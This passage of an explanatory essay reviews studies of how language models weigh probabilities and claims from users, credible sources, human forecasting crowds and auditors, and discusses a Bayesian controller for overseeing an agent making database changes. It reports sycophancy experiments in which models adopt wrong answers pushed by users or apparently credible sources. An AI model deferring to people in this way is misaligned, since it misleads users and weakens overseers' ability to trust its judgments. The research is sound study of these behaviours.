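A good Bayesian updates more on what a reliable source says. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested whether four recent models do this, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a statement backing a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the prompt gave the source a better record on previous questions. They also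 adopted it far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert, than when it came from the user. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer chose the source's more often than the user's.

That is the right direction, but the experiment counted changed answers and did not measure probabilities. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.80 and another of the ten options 0.05, and a source then picks that other option. If the source's mistakes fall evenly on the wrong options, the model should switch only if the source is right more than 64% of the time. With a less accurate source, the model should become less confident but keep its answer. We can't tell from the number of switches whether a model gave the source the right amount of weight.

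The models also differed a great deal. In a further test, half the questions were ones the model had first got wrong, and for these the suggested answer was correct. Opus 5 adopted suggestions from the user 21% of the time and from a credible source 27% of the time. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 seems hard to mislead, but it would also ignore most sound corrections.

Shapira and colleagues found that instructing models to be less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with users when they shouldn't, also made them less responsive to reliable sources. The two effects were closely correlated. In open models, they found that removing a tiny set of weights that supported deference to the user also weakened the response to reliable corrections. Training an agent to be less sycophantic could therefore make it less responsive to its auditor.

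Atwell and colleagues measured probabilities, but the person in their prompts stated a belief, not a number. They compared three versions of each question: one with no opinion, one in which someone with a common first name believed the outcome would occur, and one in which the user believed it.

| Model | Odds multiplied by, after the user's opinion | What the same shift would do to 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
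| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.2 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.5 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.2 | 0.26 |

These are average shifts on questions about conversations and social norms, so the last column is only an illustration. Among these three, only the smallest model would move far enough to stop the database change. All the models moved further for the user than for the named stranger, but the size of the gap varied widely. GPT-4o mini moved about four fifths as far for the stranger as for the user, while Llama 3.2 1B hardly moved for the stranger at all. An auditor's warning could therefore move some models much further if she types it into the conversation herself than if somebody else passes it on.

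Atwell and colleagues treat it as sycophancy when a model shifts its probability more for the user than for a stranger with no stated credentials. That is probably mostly right, but a user may know more about their own situation than the stranger does, which would justify some extra weight. Their measure of error can also count a justified response to a well-informed user as a mistake, because they calculate the correct probability from the other evidence alone.

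They also tried training the smallest model to be more consistent with Bayes' rule. One method cut the extra shift for the user by about 90%, but the model then reacted strongly to the stranger, and its total shift fell by only a third. The training had mostly removed the difference in how the model treated the two sources, which would be a poor result if one of them were an auditor with a good record.

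### Human forecasts and plain averages

Forecasting experiments give models a numerical probability from other people. This number often comes from a prediction market, where people trade contracts on future events and the price serves as a probability.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a forecasting agent built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent is given the market price at the start, then searches the web and updates a probability and notes on the evidence as it goes. Murphy scored it on the Brier Index, where a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always answers 50% gets 50. On 200 market questions, the agent scored 83.8, while copying the market price would have scored 81.5. The difference was not statistically significant, and it came entirely from one of the two batches of questions. Two rival agents that were also given the price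 scored slightly below it, but those differences were not significant either.

Copying the crowd's probability is hard to beat here because the crowd is usually much better informed than the model. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared each model's forecasts with the market price on the date the model's training data ended. Every model was less accurate than the market, with Brier scores 1.6 to 2.6 times as high.

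With a gap that large, an equal average can be worse than the market alone. Suppose the market's Brier score is 0.10 and the model's is 0.20. The average of their forecasts then scores

(0.10 + 0.20 + 2C) / 4,

where C is the average product of their errors. This is below 0.10 only if C is below 0.05. But C is often larger, because an outcome that surprises one forecaster usually surprises the other. If C is 0.09, the equal average scores 0.12. The best weighted average gives the model only about a twelfth of the weight and scores 0.099.

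When researchers fit the weights to data, the crowd again gets more weight than the model. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) combined a forecasting system with market prices on a set of questions where the market was more accurate than the system. The best blend gave the system roughly a third of the weight and was more accurate than either alone. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), the best blend gave the human crowd four times the system's weight and improved on the crowd's Brier score, from 0.149 to 0.146. The gains are small, but they show that a less accurate model can still add information that the human forecasts lack.

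These blends combine the two numbers outside the model. Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, tested whether a model can combine them itself. They asked GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 to forecast 31 questions from a public tournament, three times each. They then gave each model the median human forecast and asked it to revise its own, warning it against giving the crowd too little or too much weight.

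| Model | First forecast | After seeing the human median | Plain average of first forecast and median |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Claude 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The figures are Brier scores, so lower is better. Both models improved, but a plain average would have improved them more, and the difference was significant for both. The models made larger revisions when they were further from the crowd, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.87 between the initial gap and the size of the revision. The scores alone don't show whether the models moved too little in general, or too far on some questions and not far enough on others.

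The study by Schoenegger and colleagues is the most direct comparison between a model's revision and a simple rule, but it involves only two models from 2023 and a small set of questions. They also added the comparison with averaging after planning the study. Murphy's result suggests that newer agents at least make use of a good forecast, but it compares them with copying the forecast, not with averaging.

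*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) tested whether a human forecast helps a model judge later news by giving it a sensible starting point. Adding the current human forecast to the prompt made no measurable difference to how well the models judged which way a forecast should move.

### One event, several ways to divide it

A model can combine its probability with an auditor's only if it has a definite probability. The database agent's probability of loss should be the same whether someone asks about loss directly or asks about each cause and adds up the answers.

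In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven current models for this kind of consistency. A typical question describes reports from several news sources, along with their track records, and asks how likely a claim is to be true. In separate conversations, Potash asked for four probabilities: that the claim was true, that one of the sources was careful, that the claim was true if that source was careful, and that the claim was true if that source was careless. The last three together imply a probability for the claim, which should match the first.

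| Model | Average gap in log-odds | A direct answer of 0.17 could become |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

The last column applies each model's average gap to a database agent that gives a probability of 0.17 when asked about loss directly. Adding up the probabilities of the causes would still let the change go ahead with the best models, but could stop it with the weakest, even though the agent had received no new information.

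The averages hide some large errors. All seven models were nearly consistent on synthetic problems that stated every probability, because those only require calculation. The gaps were much larger when a claim depended on several linked facts and the prompt described the evidence in words such as "usually". Claude Haiku 5.5's average gap on these questions was 0.80. Real audit evidence is more like these questions than like problems that state every probability.

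Potash also asked some questions in three different wordings, to separate unstable answers from inconsistent ones. GLM 5.3's gaps mostly varied with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but much more of it persisted across wordings, and asking again would not remove that part. Longer reasoning didn't help either model.

An overseer can ask an agent the same question in two ways and treat a large gap between the answers as a warning, even without knowing the right answer. In every model, the direct answers were less accurate on questions with larger gaps. Their average error on questions with a gap above 0.5 was between 2.2 and 4.8 times their error on questions with a gap of at most 0.1. But the overseer can't assume that the same method is better for every model. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was inconsistent, its direct answer was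 usually worse. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the answer built up from cases was worse on average.

Some models fail simpler checks. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked two systems for the probability of each of three labels separately, when exactly one label applied. The probabilities from a decision model called Jev added up to 1.14 on average instead of 1, and those from Qwen3.8-27B added up to 0.71. Both systems also gave "one label or the other" a lower probability than the sum of the two labels' separate probabilities. An agent like this would give a lower risk of loss from "a script fault or wrong permissions" than the total it would give if asked about each cause separately.

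Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* that language models often broke the rules of probability in the same ways that people do. The best models have since become much more consistent. Potash found that nearly all answers from the seven current models passed basic checks, such as whether the probabilities of all the cases add up to 1.

### Which of the five answers this resembles

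Of the five answers, the models' observed behaviour is most like combining the two numbers by a rule that weights the second number according to who supplied it. GPT-4 and Claude 2 moved part of the way towards the crowd's probability, and moved further when the gap was larger, as any weighted average would. The newer models in Shapira and colleagues' experiment gave more weight to sources with better records. A model that treated reports as evidence would also do this, but nobody has shown that the weights match those Bayes' rule requires.

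Claude Sonnet 5 nearly defers to sources that look credible. There is less evidence that models keep one opinion and act on another. Shapira and colleagues told models that either the user or only an independent grader would see their answer, and the user's mistaken belief affected the answer about equally in both cases. If the models had only been humouring the user, they should have given the grader their own answer. Shi and colleagues paired language models in a maze, and the models often gained nothing from stating probabilities to each other until someone corrected their systematic errors.

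None of these experiments reproduces the auditor's case, in which an overseer with a known record gives a probability and the model revises its own. An experimenter testing that case would need to design the test carefully, because different rules can give the same result. If the auditor's record gives her 0.40 a likelihood ratio of 3, as in the earlier example, Bayes' rule and plain averaging both take the agent from 0.10 to 0.25. To tell the two rules apart, the experimenter would have to keep the report at 0.40 and vary the record. For instance, if she had said 0.40 before 24% of losses and 2% of safe changes, the agent should move to 0.57, but an agent that averaged would still give 0.25.

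### A Bayesian controller around the model

If language models don't reliably follow Bayes' rule, developers could put the rule in the software that runs them. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for doing this. A controller keeps explicit probabilities for whatever matters to the decision, such as whether a piece of code will pass its tests, and decides which model to consult, when to stop and when to ask a person. It treats every message, including human feedback, as an uncertain observation:

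new probability of an outcome ∝ old probability × (probability of the message given that outcome)^α.

The sign ∝ means the controller rescales the results to sum to 1. The exponent α is a reliability weight for the source. When α is 1, the formula is Bayes' rule, and when α is 0, the message has no effect. The controller uses records of past tasks to estimate how probable each message is under each outcome, so the language models don't have to be Bayesian.

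Papamarkou and colleagues identify two main dangers. The controller can be wrong about what a message means, and messages that look independent can share a cause, such as the same underlying model or retrieved documents. Either can make the controller too confident. They recommend checking the controller's probabilities against outcomes, lowering α when sources overlap, and handing the decision to a person when the controller's confidence is fragile. They specifically advise pooling human and AI opinions conservatively if the two are likely to be correlated.

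A lower α can correct for repetition. If an auditor gives the same warning three times, an α of one third makes the three messages together count as one. But a single warning then counts for only a third of what it should. If the warning has a likelihood ratio of 3, the agent would hold back if it gave the warning full weight. With α at one third, its credence rises only from 0.10 to 0.14 and it goes ahead, as it would with any α below about 0.74. A low α is conservative in the sense that the agent is slow to change its mind, which is not the safe choice when the new message is a warning.

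Another problem is that one of the suggested ways to set α puts frequently consulted sources at a disadvantage. It adds up a source's errors over every task in which the controller has consulted it, and gives less weight to sources with larger totals. Suppose two auditors are equally accurate, with an average error of 0.3 on the method's logarithmic scale, but the controller has consulted one of them 20 times and the other 10 times. With the method's sensitivity setting at 1, the first auditor gets about a twentieth of the second's weight. Using average errors instead of totals would fix this. Papamarkou and colleagues present their examples as starting points, not finished algorithms.

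The controller also has to detect that a decision is fragile before it can hand the decision to a person, and it may fail to do so if its model leaves out a possibility such as wrong permissions.

Murphy cited this proposal and tested a form of explicit updating. He replayed the same search results for 80 questions and had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, rate how typical each result would be if the event were going to happen and if it weren't. A formula turned the ratings into likelihood ratios and applied them in sequence. The best version scored 65.7 on the Brier Index, above the starting probabilities (63.1) but below the forecasting agent's own running estimate (70.4). That version used an exponent of 0.35, which Murphy chose using the same 80 questions, so it may score lower on new ones.

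The fault may have been in the likelihood ratios rather than in Bayes' rule. When Murphy asked the model directly for a likelihood ratio, its answers were too extreme and often in the wrong direction. This is a problem for any scheme in which a language model turns an auditor's words into virtual evidence. Papamarkou and colleagues would instead have the controller learn from recorded outcomes, which should work better for routine database changes than for the rare failures that auditors worry about most.
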